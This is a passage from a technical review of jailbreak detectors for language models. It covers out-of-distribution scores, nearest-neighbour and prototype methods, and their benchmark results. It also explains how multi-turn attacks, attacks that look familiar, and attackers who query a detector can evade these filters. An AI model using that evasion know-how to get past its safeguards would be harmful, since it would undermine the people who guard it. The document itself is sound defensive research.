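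Energy surprisingly did worse than the Mahalanobis distance on a network trained specifically to separate energies. Yang and colleagues don't explain the result, but the small number of classes is a likely reason. GPT-2's embedding has 768 dimensions and the energy depends on only two logits, so the embedding can change in at least 766 independent directions without affecting the energy. The two scores also used different inputs. The logits came from the last token's vector, while the Mahalanobis distance used an average over all tokens from the second-to-last layer. Base64 encoding changes nearly every token, so it may shift that average more than it shifts the last token's vector.

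Some of these jailbreaks may also be easy to detect, because the familiar prompts had fewer than 100 characters and several of the attacks wrap a request in long role-play instructions. A detector based on length alone might catch many of them.

### When an attack looks harmless

T3, the detector built by Ganguly and colleagues, relies entirely on unfamiliarity. They argue that adversarial prompts must depart from normal language to work, so they train T3 only on safe prompts, about 40,000 of them. For each new prompt, T3 computes four nearest-neighbour statistics in each of three sentence encoders and checks whether these twelve numbers are typical of safe prompts.

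On OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, T3 flagged 2.0% of safe prompts at a threshold that caught 95% of the harmful texts, while the best baseline flagged 75.2%. (This is the reverse of the usual FPR95.) But the safe prompts were instructions to an assistant, so the detector could have separated the two groups by their style. Uppaal and colleagues showed that such a change of domain is easy to detect. The result on OR-Bench, which tests whether a filter wrongly rejects harmless prompts, is stronger. Ganguly and colleagues report 75% fewer such rejections there than with traditional methods.

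Being unfamiliar and being harmful are separate properties, so a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs can raise a false alarm on a harmless question about an unusual medical scan and miss a harmful request in everyday language. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) measured the false alarms of JailDAM, a detector that learns only from harmless examples. When the test added harmless data from new domains, including questions about medical images, JailDAM's AUROC fell from 91% to 71%. It still caught 95% of the attacks, but its precision dropped from 95% to 57%, which means 43% of its alarms were false.

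Attacks can also look familiar, which limits how many a detector can catch. Suppose 40% of attacks have embeddings distributed exactly like those of familiar harmless prompts. Any threshold that accepts 95% of the harmless prompts then also accepts 95% of those attacks, so at least 38% of all attacks get through. This holds whether the detector uses energy, Mahalanobis distance or any other function of the embedding.

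Attacks spread over several messages come close to this case. Each message can look harmless while the conversation moves gradually towards a harmful request. The paper's own detector, described below, failed on such conversations until its training data included examples of them. Five to ten examples were enough to improve it greatly.

### Distance to harmful and harmless examples

That detector, RCS, compares a prompt with both kinds of example. It takes the embedding from a middle layer of the language model that it protects, and a small trained network then compresses it. In the nearest-neighbour version, the score is

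RCS score = distance to the 50th-nearest harmless example − distance to the 50th-nearest harmful example

A higher score means the prompt is more likely to be an attack. The paper interprets the score as an approximation to the log ratio of the density of harmful prompts to that of harmless prompts.

On a mixed benchmark that included an attack type held out from training, this version had an AUROC of 97.7% with the LLaVA model, and a Mahalanobis version had 98.6%. JailDAM had 78.9% on the same benchmark, or 91.5% when it also learned from harmful examples. But at their chosen thresholds, the two versions of RCS rejected 10% and 15% of harmless prompts, which would be a lot for a public service.

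Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, use prototypes instead of stored examples. They fine-tune a sentence encoder so that pairs of harmful prompts, and pairs of harmless ones, become more similar than mixed pairs. They then cluster each group, which gives between 4 and 12 prototypes per group. If d_h and d_b are the cosine distances to the nearest harmful and harmless prototypes, their method, JDPI, computes

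P(harmful) = exp(−d_h/T) / [ exp(−d_h/T) + exp(−d_b/T) ]

Neither RCS nor JDPI is an energy score, although JDPI's denominator looks like one. The example below computes an energy score for the same distances, T log [exp(−d_h/T) + exp(−d_b/T)], at T = 0.1.

| Prompt | d_h | d_b | P(harmful) | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.88 | −0.09 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.88 | −0.69 |

Prompt B is far from every known example, so its energy score is lower. JDPI gives both prompts the same probability because it depends only on the difference between the distances, as does RCS. These detectors estimate whether a prompt is more like the harmful or the harmless examples, while an energy score estimates whether it is like any of them. A guardrail could use both and send prompts that are far from all known examples to a person or a slower check.

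JDPI's accuracy was 94.1% and 95.2% on two sets of prompts, within 0.3 points of a linear classifier trained on the same embeddings. Qiu and Li also applied each detector to datasets other than the one it was built from. Averaged over 12 such tests, JDPI was 1.6 points more accurate than the classifier. It flagged fewer harmless inputs (33%, compared with 47%) but missed more harmful ones (26%, compared with 17%).

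They also tested conversations in which the attack was spread over several messages. JDPI wrongly flagged 51% of the harmless conversations when it scored each message alone, but 22% when it scored all the user's messages up to that point together. Scoring them together also missed slightly fewer attacks. More context can therefore help a detector even if the scoring method stays the same.

An attacker who knows a detector or can query it can craft inputs that its score rates as familiar. Yang and colleagues' test doesn't measure how well energy or the Mahalanobis distance would withstand such inputs, because its ten attack methods were designed to get past language models, not OOD scores.
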